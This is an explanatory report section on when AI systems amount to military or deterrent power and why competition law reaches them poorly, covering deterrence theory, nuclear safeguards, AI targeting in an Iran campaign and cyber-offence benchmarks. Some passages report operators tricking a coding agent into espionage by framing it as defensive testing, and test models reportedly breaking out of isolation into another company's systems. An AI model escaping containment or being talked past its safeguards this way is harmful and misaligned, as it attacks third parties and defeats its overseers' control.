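# AI with military and deterrent power: which rules apply beyond competition law and law enforcement

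## Hard power, deterrence and a regulator's remit

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do things that matter to armies and to the balance of power between states, such as breaking into defended computer networks or helping officers choose targets. Competition law and criminal law apply to the companies that build these systems as to any other company, but neither determines who may hold a military capability or how they may use it. The rules that address this more directly are scattered across export controls, the law of war, military contracts, arms control treaties and newer AI statutes. Governments wrote the older rules for missiles, uranium and machine tools, and how far they cover software is disputed.

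### Hard power and coercion

The political scientist Joseph Nye, speaking in 2004 about the book *Soft Power*, described power as the ability to get others to do what one wants by threatening them, paying them, or attracting them so that they come to want the same thing. Soft power works by attraction, while hard power works by force, threat or payment. A government that masses tanks on a border until its neighbour gives up a disputed port is using hard power. Nye traced hard power to both economic and military might, but military power matters most here.

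Having military power does not guarantee the intended result. In 2003 the United States wanted to send its Fourth Infantry Division through Turkey into northern Iraq. The Turkish parliament refused, in Nye's account because American policy had become so unpopular, and the division went by sea and arrived late to the war. Nye used the example to argue against relying on force alone, so he is not a neutral source, but it still shows the limits of having an army.

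Coercion is a narrower idea: getting someone to act by threatening a harm that they can avoid by giving way. A kidnapper who returns a hostage unharmed for a ransom has used coercion. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, contrasted coercion with brute force, which takes or holds a thing without needing anyone's cooperation. Brute force works when it is used, but the power to hurt works best in reserve, because only harm still to come gives the victim a reason to comply. For the same reason, the victim has to know what the demand is and believe that complying will bring relief. The two sides also need some common interest, if only in avoiding the damage.

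The same weapon can be used for brute force or coercion, and Schelling thought the difference lay as often in the intent as in the instrument. It can also depend on the observer. Germany bombed London in 1940 to frighten Londoners, but Churchill's government saw the bombs mainly as a cause of late trains and lost working hours. Attacking a power grid to shut down an enemy's radar stations is brute force, while threatening a city with a winter without heating is coercion. Even professionals confuse the two. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military practitioners, criticised a draft of American joint doctrine for using "compellence", a term for one form of coercion, to describe what Schelling had called brute force.

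### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by convincing them that the act would fail or bring unacceptable losses. States rely on it because they cannot be sure of one another's intentions and so look to their own strength for safety, as the think tank Defense Priorities argued in *Grand Strategy* (2025). Colonel Aihito Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* quotes the American theorist Glenn Snyder's distinction between deterrence, which works on the enemy's intentions, and defence, which reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. For example, a minefield deters an army that decides not to cross it, and serves as defence if the army's tanks try to cross and the mines stop them.

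Snyder also distinguished two kinds of deterrence, and *Beyond deterrence* (2023) traces the usual terms for them to a 1961 book. Deterrence by denial persuades the opponent that an attack will fail, as when a mountain state mines its passes and digs guns into the rock. Deterrence by punishment persuades the opponent that the harm it would suffer in return would outweigh the gains of even a successful attack, as when a nuclear-armed state threatens to destroy the attacker's cities. Punishment does not directly stop an attack. Schelling remarked that a hundred million deaths would be useless in halting a Soviet attack, especially if they came after it.

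Deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment have opposite weaknesses, as Yamashita explains using a 1959 paper by Snyder. With denial, an attacker can be fairly sure that the defender will fight for its own territory, but can estimate the losses and bear them. Punishment threatens far greater damage, but the attacker may doubt that it will come, since carrying out the threat invites a reply in kind. Alexander George expressed this weighing of probability, losses and gain as an inequality. Snyder conceded that the line between denial and punishment is not absolutely sharp, since a strong defence also hurts the attacker. Yamashita ties denial to conventional forces and punishment to nuclear ones, but allows that newer non-nuclear weapons might also be used for punishment. Software that could reliably black out a country would be a candidate. Whether any AI model can do that is a separate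 question of evidence, not of definition.

### What a remit is

A remit is the set of matters that the law empowers an authority to decide. A food inspector can close a restaurant over rats in the kitchen but not over the owner's unpaid taxes, however good the evidence. Only a change in the law or a court's interpretation of it can widen a remit, regardless of the authority's expertise or concern.

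Competition authorities protect rivalry between firms. The European Commission, the US Federal Trade Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority investigate cartels, dominant firms that shut out rivals, and mergers. Depending on the country, they can fine a firm, order it to change its conduct, or try to stop a deal. Their test is harm to competition. An authority may object to a merger of two missile makers because the army would have one fewer supplier and might pay more. It has no say in whether the missiles should be built or whom the army may target with them.

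Police and prosecutors need a criminal law that forbids an act before they can investigate it or bring a suspect to court. Much of their work starts after someone has been harmed, but laws on attempt, conspiracy and forbidden possession let them act sooner, for example by seizing an unlicensed gun before anyone fires it. Their powers generally end at the border. Beyond it, they depend on help from another state, which may be the one that sheltered the offender.

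Security and intelligence agencies identify threats to the state and help counter them. Britain's MI5 watches for spies, terrorists and saboteurs at home, while the US Central Intelligence Agency gathers intelligence abroad. These agencies mostly supply information and warnings. MI5 officers have no power of arrest, and the 1947 US law that created the CIA denies it police powers. The agencies also do not normally decide which products a company may sell. Some run covert or cyber operations, which gives them an interest in acquiring capabilities that a regulator might want to restrict.

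### Five questions to ask of a regime

A regime is a set of rules that specifies what object it covers, what event triggers it, whom it binds, who enforces it and how anyone would detect a breach. Civil nuclear safeguards specify all five unusually clearly. The US Department of Energy (2021) describes them as the technical measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that a state accounts for its nuclear material and does not divert it to weapons. States without nuclear weapons accept safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model text for their agreements.

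Nuclear safeguards cover physical material. They apply to all source or special fissionable material, in practice chiefly uranium, thorium and plutonium, in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities. They do not cover mining or ore processing. The full procedures begin when material pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment leaves the plant that produced it, or when a state imports such material. For less refined material, a state only has to report certain exports and imports. The obligations bind the state, including for what private operators do on its territory. The state must run a national accounting system, and the agency can check that system's findings with its own measurements.

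Detection depends on accounting for nuclear material. Operators and inspectors measure what enters a defined area, what leaves it and what remains, and the agency then states how much is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. Containment and surveillance measures, such as seals and cameras, supplement these records. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly what a first bomb would take, within one month, as the IAEA reminded Iran in a letter of July 2025. The model text also names deterrence as a purpose, since a state that expects early discovery has less reason to cheat.

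Enforcement is the weakest of the five answers. The IAEA has no troops and cannot force its way into a site. Its board of governors can call on a state to take urgent action, and can report the state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted.

This is a large and mostly routine operation. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, and by mid-2025 it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. Checking declared material is easier than showing that a country has no undeclared material. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, said in June 2026 that the agency had concluded for 75 states that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use, a finding known as the "broader conclusion".

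The IAEA's model safeguards text contains a military exception, a limit that matters for any attempt to copy safeguards. A state may take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military activity that its treaty promises do not forbid. The standard example is fuel for a submarine's reactor. The state must say that it will not make explosives with the material, and it must keep the agency informed of the total quantity outside safeguards. The agency agrees to the timing and the reporting, but it neither approves the military activity nor receives secret information about it.

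The other limit is that the IAEA cannot inspect sites without the state's consent. On 12 June 2025 its board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. It estimated that Iran then held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. A year later, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA could give neither the size nor the location of the stockpile, and its inspectors had entered only the Bushehr power plant during the period the report covered. In November 2026 four Western governments were still asking Iran to let inspectors into the bombed sites, as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

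### Models, weights and access

The AI systems at issue are general-purpose ones, which *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, in Security Management, describes as able to perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, often many billions of them. Training, the process of setting those numbers, is slow and expensive. Once training is done, the weights can be stored in computer files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model.

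Companies offer models mainly through remote access or as open weights. With remote access, the customer sends a request over a network to computers the company controls and gets back an answer, but never receives a copy of the weights. The company can keep records, refuse requests and close accounts. In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic switched off two of its models for every customer worldwide after a US government order, as Tsiporah Fried recounts in *Who Governs the Machine?*. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot switch off the copies because they are on other people's machines.

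Control over remote access therefore delays risks more than it prevents them. *Beyond the binary*, a Centre for Future Generations paper on open-weight AI, found that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months. A government that restricts a closed model may soon face a downloadable equivalent, quite possibly from a foreign developer.

Dual use means having both civilian and military uses. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is both a fertiliser and an ingredient of explosives. In software the two uses can be almost the same act, since a program that finds a flaw in a hospital's network can help a technician repair it or an attacker exploit it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports this difficulty under the heading of cyberattacks. Uranium is also dual-use, but it is heavy and hard to make, and a missing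 kilogram shows up in inventory records. Nuclear-style accounting would not detect the theft of an AI model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

### Private builders and rules made for states

Private companies build these general-purpose systems, but most rules on force assume that states own the weapons. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, contrasts AI with nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, where public money drove the discoveries. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. The figures cover different years and kinds of spending, but adjusting for this would not close the gap. The companies also know their models better than any regulator does.

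Private firms have long made weapons, but an AI company may keep control of its product after selling it to an army. A shipyard builds a frigate to a navy's order and hands it over, and officers under the state's command then decide where it sails. An AI company may build its model for the general market, sell it to an army as one customer among thousands, and keep running it on its own computers under its own terms of use. Fried sees a tension in private actors developing systems that "increasingly function as instruments of national power". The US Department of War and Anthropic fell out over this in early 2026, when the department wanted to use the company's model for any lawful purpose and the company insisted on keeping limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Fried reads the department's worry as more about who decides than about the particular limits.

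The difficulty is smaller where the state already directs its firms. Segal writes that the interests of technology companies and the state in China do not always overlap, but there is little question that the Communist Party is in command. Segal finds no settled balance between companies and government in the United States.

In a hypothetical example, called the grid case below, a company with 5% of its market has a model that could disrupt a foreign country's power grid. It sells the model to hospitals and to its own country's army. The company is too small to dominate its market and has committed no offence. The hospitals use the model to look for weaknesses in their own networks. The army may want it for deterrence. If the foreign government learns of the model, it has to plan for an attack that a private firm made possible.

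## When an AI capability amounts to military power

Most AI systems that are useful to armies are no more weapons than a lorry is. Someone has to distinguish these tools from capabilities that change what one state can do to another. In the United States, much of that task has gone to the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service. According to Leicht's essay *Locked Down*, Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity asks the agency to define which models are a matter for national security authorities, and the government plans to classify the designations. People outside the agency therefore need a test that relies on public evidence.

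### Four criteria

Four criteria are proposed here: serious effect, the reactions of other states, scarcity, and performance outside the laboratory.

A capability has a serious effect if its holder can use it to impose grave harm or to take away something an opponent could otherwise do. The first is the basis of deterrence by punishment, and the second of deterrence by denial. A model that located an enemy's hidden submarines would kill nobody by itself, but an enemy that relied on those submarines to strike back would lose that option. The harm also has to be serious for a state. Stealing a company's customer list is a crime, but it would not lead a government to make a major concession, such as giving up a port.

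Other states have to plan around a capability of that size by moving forces, buying defences or changing their own threats. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, describes several ways AI could undermine a deterrent. For example, a breakthrough might prevent the victim of an attack from responding or from identifying the attacker with confidence. States have to plan early because armed forces change slowly. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and means to keep the class in service until late in the century.

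In November 2025 Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. This did little to reassure them, since a state with such a breakthrough would keep it secret. Secrecy also makes other states' reactions an unreliable guide to whether a capability amounts to military power, because governments respond to what they believe. They can spend billions responding to a bluff, and they won't change their plans for a real capability they haven't heard of until it is first used.

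Scarcity matters because military power is relative. If every state has a capability, none gains an advantage from it, though all may be worse off. The scarce resource may be the model itself or the data, trained staff and equipment it needs. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that military competition depends on how broadly a force integrates a capability rather than on who fields the most advanced system first.

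Performance outside the laboratory means working against real, defended targets often enough for a commander to rely on it. A tool that works three times in ten may suit a spy who can quietly try again, but it is little use to a general who needs a radar station disabled at a set time.

Two of these criteria, serious effect and field performance, are necessary for military power. Scarcity affects how much advantage the holder gains and for how long, while other states' plans are mainly evidence that they believe in the threat.

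### Logistics planners, drone autopilots and chatbots

A logistics planner fails on direct effect. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined how AI software could speed up ammunition resupply for US Army artillery units. Supply can decide a battle, but the planner only makes an existing army faster, and a state with the software but no shells gains nothing. CSET also found that the main obstacle was access to data, not software development. Individual units keep much of the data in slides and spreadsheets in their own formats, so someone who stole the planner would not get the data it needs. CSET's other case, the planning of air sorties, is closer to qualifying as military power. US forces plan each day's sorties on a 72-hour cycle, and a much shorter cycle would leave an enemy less time to move. But the aircraft still do the harm, and a definition broad enough to include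 every tool that helps an army would also include payroll software.

A drone autopilot flies the aircraft and may steer it to a target when the radio link fails. One small drone can do little harm to a state, but large numbers can do much more. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), chief digital and AI officer of the US Department of War, told Congress that Ukraine's model relies on millions of drones a year, many costing less than $1,000. Stanley called shooting down a $20,000 drone with a multi-million-dollar missile a losing equation. Other states are clearly planning around this, and the department is putting billions of dollars into unmanned systems and testing semi-autonomous swarms. Scarcity can't be a necessary condition for military power, because cheap drones are plentiful and Ukrainian and Russian officers would still count them as military power. The autopilot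 adds to that power by letting fewer people fly more aircraft, though the capacity to manufacture drones probably matters as much as the software.

A persuasive chatbot can be dangerous without being hard power. Generous and colleagues cite a controversial Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time, far more often than people did, and they note that smaller shifts would swing some elections. That inference goes well beyond the result, because voters hear from several sides and may change an opinion without changing their vote. Persuasion is also closer to what Nye called soft power. A government may reasonably worry about a foreign chatbot in its elections, but rules on campaigning and online platforms fit that problem better than rules on weapons. However, a chatbot used in an attack, for example to talk an engineer at a power company into giving away a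 password, belongs with the tools for breaking into networks.

### Targeting aids and the Iran campaign

The Maven Smart System is a targeting aid that Palantir builds for the US military. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that it picks out objects in imagery, manages target lists and uses generative AI to plan operations, among other functions. The system grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017, when intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video.

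The US military used Maven heavily in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Stanley credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. Breaking Defense reported that this took 38 days, which averages about 340 targets a day. *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called the effort nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq.

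Anthropic's model Claude ran inside Maven. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but little is publicly known about Claude's exact role. The early confirmation came from two unnamed sources, and the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using the model, as George Washington University's *Anthropic's Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) noted that week. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that lists its uses as intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. These could include anything from summarising intercepted messages to proposing a building to bomb.

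Stanley was the first senior US official to acknowledge explicitly that the military had used a chatbot in the strikes, but the acknowledgment was about a different model, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reports that Stanley said Maven was already using Grok, in sworn testimony for a lawsuit over data-centre turbines. Stanley counted Grok among four models able to support national security work, according to Ynet's *Pentagon used Musk's Grok AI to fire thousands of missiles at Iran*. If four models can do the job, none is very scarce. Other armies are more likely to lack the system around the model, which in Maven's case took seven years of work and has more than 50,000 users. CSET reports that an American corps using that system demonstrated that 20 people could do targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003.

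It is hard to know how much of the campaign's pace came from AI. Stanley told Congress that the systems had cut targeting from days to seconds and synchronising targets from weeks to hours. These may be different steps, but Stanley did not say how either was measured, and was arguing for more investment at the time. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on Maven's performance in the war. A fair measure would compare the same air force with and without Maven, which a count of targets does not do.

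A count of targets also does not show whether they were the right ones. On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare 2026) cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Kane and Chaudhry warn more generally that operators may defer to the machine when its recommendations are fluent and include precise coordinates. Cooper answers that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot.

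Even with these doubts, Maven crosses the threshold as part of a force that has the missiles and aircraft to act on its lists. In a state with no air force and no missiles, the same software could only show where targets were. After three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, and Iran had to plan around an enemy that could sustain that rate. Early in the campaign, Iran also targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones and missiles, which Stanley took as an attempt to control the means of producing AI.

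### Models that find and exploit software flaws

Of the five examples, a model that finds software flaws is the hardest to classify and has the most test results. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a program, from developing an exploit, which is a way to use that weakness to make the program do something its owner never authorised. An attacker needs to do both, and usually has to move through several more machines before reaching anything valuable.

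Researchers test the whole sequence of an attack on a cyber range, a simulated network in which experts have planted weaknesses. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported how public models had performed against a simulated company network. Over eighteen months, the best of them went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, though none finished it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the best early-2026 model completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier, and that a full attempt cost about £65.

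Within weeks, a model with restricted access completed a comparable attack. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second test, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower is more relevant to power grids. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs physical equipment.

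Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), mainly in developing exploits. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's access programme included up to $100 million in usage credits, so more searching may explain much of the rise. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one minor vulnerability and four false positives from Mythos.

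Chinese open-weight models are the main test of whether this capability stays scarce. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had just launched Kimi K3 and planned to release its weights within days. The institutes tested the model on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In ExploitBench the model is given a flaw and tries to get from a simple crash to running code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome.

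Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier. It never reached the benchmark's top level, which the best closed models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It still completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers do not get the versions that outperformed Kimi K3.

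A success rate of one in ten may be enough for an attacker who can afford to keep trying, though it would not satisfy a commander. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but did not predict that they would repeat Mythos's jump. The lead among closed models was even shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones less than a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, as Axios reported in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

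Lack of hacking skill is also becoming less of a barrier. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND gave AI agents the same hacking challenges they had earlier given to people. The people had eight hours and could use chatbots from August 2025, but almost never solved the harder challenges. The agents, which ran on Claude models from early 2026, solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. Their instructions were simple and took no knowledge of hacking to write.

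A newer test comes closer to field conditions. The security firm Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested the GPT-6 Astra model on 226 challenges that used current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, against 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely deployed database system and an up-to-date mobile device. It solved no challenges in the top tier, and its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. It solved 39% of the "hard" challenges but only 30% of the "medium" ones, so the firm's advance estimates of difficulty are rough.

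### AI in real attacks

The best-known real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators misled Claude's coding agent by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from scouting networks to sorting stolen data, and the operators stepped in at only a few decision points. The campaign targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and breached a small number of them.

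Woodward and Rogoyski interpret this evidence cautiously. The group's tools were unsophisticated and largely open source. The AI-run campaigns observed so far relied on unpatched systems, default credentials and exposed services, all of which a competent administrator can fix. The model's output contained exaggerated findings and some made-up results, so people had to check it. The NCSC also found that attacks by current models tend to be fairly easy to detect. Spying on thirty organisations also falls well short of disabling them. If this is all AI adds, it makes familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent, which is a problem for police and network administrators more than for the military.

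Some of that argument is already out of date. Astra found flaws in current software that administrators could not have patched, because no patch existed yet. Human checking also matters less once a model can build a working exploit, since the exploit shows that the flaw is real. In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company thought it had isolated for testing used a previously unknown vulnerability while breaking into another company's production systems. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* accordingly urges policymakers to treat such models as a national security risk that needs urgent action. Even a model that could exploit only familiar weaknesses would threaten a country whose hospitals and utilities are full of them.

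The sceptics' case is stronger for defended targets. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and they start with the attacker already inside the network. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include human defenders. Defenders can also use the same models. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage shifts to areas where humans still add something, such as niche skills, insiders and operations that reach physical equipment. A grid attack would need at least an operation that reaches physical equipment, and probably engineers who know that grid.

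On this evidence, the best models give their holders serious offensive power against ordinary, weakly defended networks. The nearest public result for power grids is Cooling Tower, a simulation with no defenders. To coerce a state, the holder would have to be able to attack successfully on demand and repeatedly, even though the victim would start fixing the weaknesses exploited in the first attack.

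### The grid case

The grid case concerns a company with 5% of its market that sells one model to hospitals and to its own country's army. Suppose supervised trials have supplied the missing evidence. The model was tested on replicas of a foreign country's grid controls, with defenders at work, and cut the power in most attempts. Rivals are about six months behind. The company keeps the weights on its own computers and sells remote access. The hospitals get the model with its safeguards on. The army has a contract for a version with fewer safeguards, but has attacked nobody. The foreign government has heard about the trials and has started buying spare transformers and drafting a threat of its own. The model meets all four criteria in the army's hands, even though the hospitals use the same weights for maintenance.

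## What competition law can and cannot reach

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) gives authorities little power over the company in the grid case. The company has made no agreement with a rival, is too small to dominate its market and is not buying another company, so a competition authority that learned of its model would have no grounds to open a case. Authorities have more influence over the industry that supplies the company with chips and computing power. Competition law can also hinder AI companies' joint efforts to restrain themselves.

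### Cartels, dominance and mergers

Rivals form a cartel when they agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit how much they produce. Five road builders who agree to take turns submitting the lowest bid are a cartel, even if they build good roads. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) forbid such agreements.

Competition law prohibits a firm from using a dominant position to keep rivals out, for example by refusing to supply shops that also stock a competitor's goods. It does not prohibit winning most of a market by selling a better product. EU courts presume dominance at a market share of 50%, and findings of dominance below 40% are rare. American courts usually require a larger share.

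Merger control works in advance. In the United States, companies must report most large deals and wait before completing them. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) gives the new reporting threshold as $133.9 million, though the agencies can investigate smaller deals. The American test is whether a merger may substantially lessen competition, and the EU's is whether it would significantly impede effective competition.

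Competition law addresses losses of rivalry that leave customers with higher prices, poorer quality or slower innovation. An authority that finds such harm can fine a firm (in the EU, up to 10% of worldwide turnover), order it to change its conduct, or make it sell part of its business. In the United States, cartel members can also go to prison, and their victims can sue for three times their losses.

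### Market shares and coercive power

All of these tests concern market power, which is a poor guide to the power to coerce a state. A worked example of a merger shows how much the two kinds of power can differ.

Authorities often begin with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's market share in percentage points. A market with one firm scores 100² = 10,000, and one with a hundred equal firms scores 100. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*.

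US agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ and FTC Issue Draft Merger Guidelines* (2023) explains that the agencies proposed these figures to replace the 2,500 and 200 in their 2010 guidelines, returning to thresholds from 1982. Davis Polk's *DOJ and FTC release draft merger guidelines* describes a second presumption, against mergers that create a firm with more than 30% of the market and raise the index by more than 100. The final guidelines of December 2023 kept both presumptions. In February 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the new chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced that the guidelines would stay in force. Companies can rebut either presumption, and the agencies can challenge a merger below the thresholds if they have other evidence of harm.

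Suppose six companies sell general-purpose models and have market shares of 30, 25, 20, 16, 5 and 4%. The index is 900 + 625 + 400 + 256 + 25 + 16 = 2,222, so the market is already highly concentrated. If the two smallest companies merge, the index rises by 2 × 5 × 4 = 40, and the new company has 9% of the market. Neither presumption applies, even if those two companies had the only models able to disrupt a power grid. If the companies with 20% and 16% merged instead, the index would rise by 640, and the agencies would presume harm to competition even if both companies' models could only do harmless tasks such as drafting letters.

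An agency could define the market more narrowly, since a market consists of the products that customers treat as substitutes. If the army will accept only a model that can attack a grid, the relevant market may be models with that ability. The two small companies would then hold 56% and 44% of it by sales, and their merger would raise the index from about 5,060 to 10,000. Agencies do define such narrow markets for weapons. But, as in a merger of missile makers, the agency would be protecting the army as a customer, and its remedy would be to keep two independent suppliers of a grid-disrupting model. It would not consider the risk to the country whose grid could be attacked, because that country is not a customer.

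A capability may also never enter a market. A company that keeps a model for its own research has no customers to overcharge. Competition law applies even less to an army that builds a model itself. In *FENIN* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice held that a public body is not acting as a business when it buys goods for a non-commercial purpose. The US Supreme Court held in 2004 that the antitrust laws did not apply to the Postal Service, which is closer to commerce than an army is, because it was part of the federal government.

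### Remedies that create more holders

Breaking up a steel company gives each successor some of the mills, and the total capacity stays the same. If a court split an AI company in two, it could give both successors a full copy of the weights, and each would have a good commercial reason to ask for one. Two companies would then hold the capability, each with its own staff and networks to protect.

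Competition remedies can also require a company to share its technology. In 1956 the telephone company AT&T settled an American antitrust case by agreeing to license nearly 8,000 existing patents, most of them for free. Many firms outside the telephone industry benefited. If a similar order covered an AI model that could disrupt a power grid, every licensee would gain that capability.

Some remedies, such as fines and orders blocking a merger, do not change how many companies hold a dangerous model. In a break-up, a judge could also give the model to only one successor company, but would need a reason from outside competition law, because a break-up is meant to create effective rivals. Spreading the capability among several companies can also have benefits. A government with several suppliers is less exposed to one company's refusal, and no company can threaten to withdraw a capability that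 only it has.

Foster and Arnold examined for CSET how breaking up large technology firms might affect the Pentagon's access to AI. They wrote while Microsoft still held the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract, which the department cancelled in 2021. They deliberately posed questions instead of answering them, and the central one was how breakups would affect innovation. Large firms have the data, computing power and talent that much American AI research depends on, and the Pentagon benefits both as a direct customer and through contractors who adapt consumer technology. Smaller firms might innovate less because they lack these resources, or more because they face stronger competition. They might also pay more attention to military needs.

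Foster and Arnold then considered acquisition. A smaller company may find the barriers to military work harder to overcome, and foreign markets could draw it away from the Pentagon. Last, they considered containment, or whether the United States could keep strategically important tools from its adversaries after a break-up. They singled out cybersecurity as a key factor.

Events since then have helped with acquisition more than with containment. By 2026 the Pentagon had several capable models to choose from, which limited the damage when it fell out with Anthropic. Containment probably depends less on the number of holders than on how well the least secure one protects its weights. A large company with poor security is a greater risk than two careful small ones, but a judge in an antitrust case would not normally compare their security.

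### The state as buyer

The government that enforces competition law may also want the capability. The US Department of War reviews mergers among its suppliers and advises the antitrust agencies, which decide whether to sue. In 2022 Lockheed Martin dropped its bid to buy Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of missile engines, after the FTC sued to protect competition among the military's suppliers. In 2006 the FTC let Boeing and Lockheed Martin combine their rocket-launch businesses in United Launch Alliance, although it expected the venture to harm competition. The department had told the FTC that the national security benefits would outweigh that harm. In both cases the FTC considered the American military's needs as a customer.

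Security arguments also influence which competition laws legislators are willing to pass. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, writes that opponents of a 2022 package of US antitrust reforms used the idea of an AI arms race with China as one of their key arguments. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists antitrust among the tools states use to constrain AI companies, and protection from antitrust among the favours states do for them. A government's choice between the two depends partly on whether it needs the company.

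American antitrust enforcers have become less independent, which might make them less able to resist such pressure. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Department of Justice is. A president who wants a particular merger for military reasons now has authority over both the buyer and the enforcers.

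The state may still enforce competition law strictly, because an army that buys weapons has good reason to want several suppliers, as the Aerojet case shows. But an enforcer acting for the army as a customer will not look for reasons to deny it the weapon.

### Defence exceptions in European law

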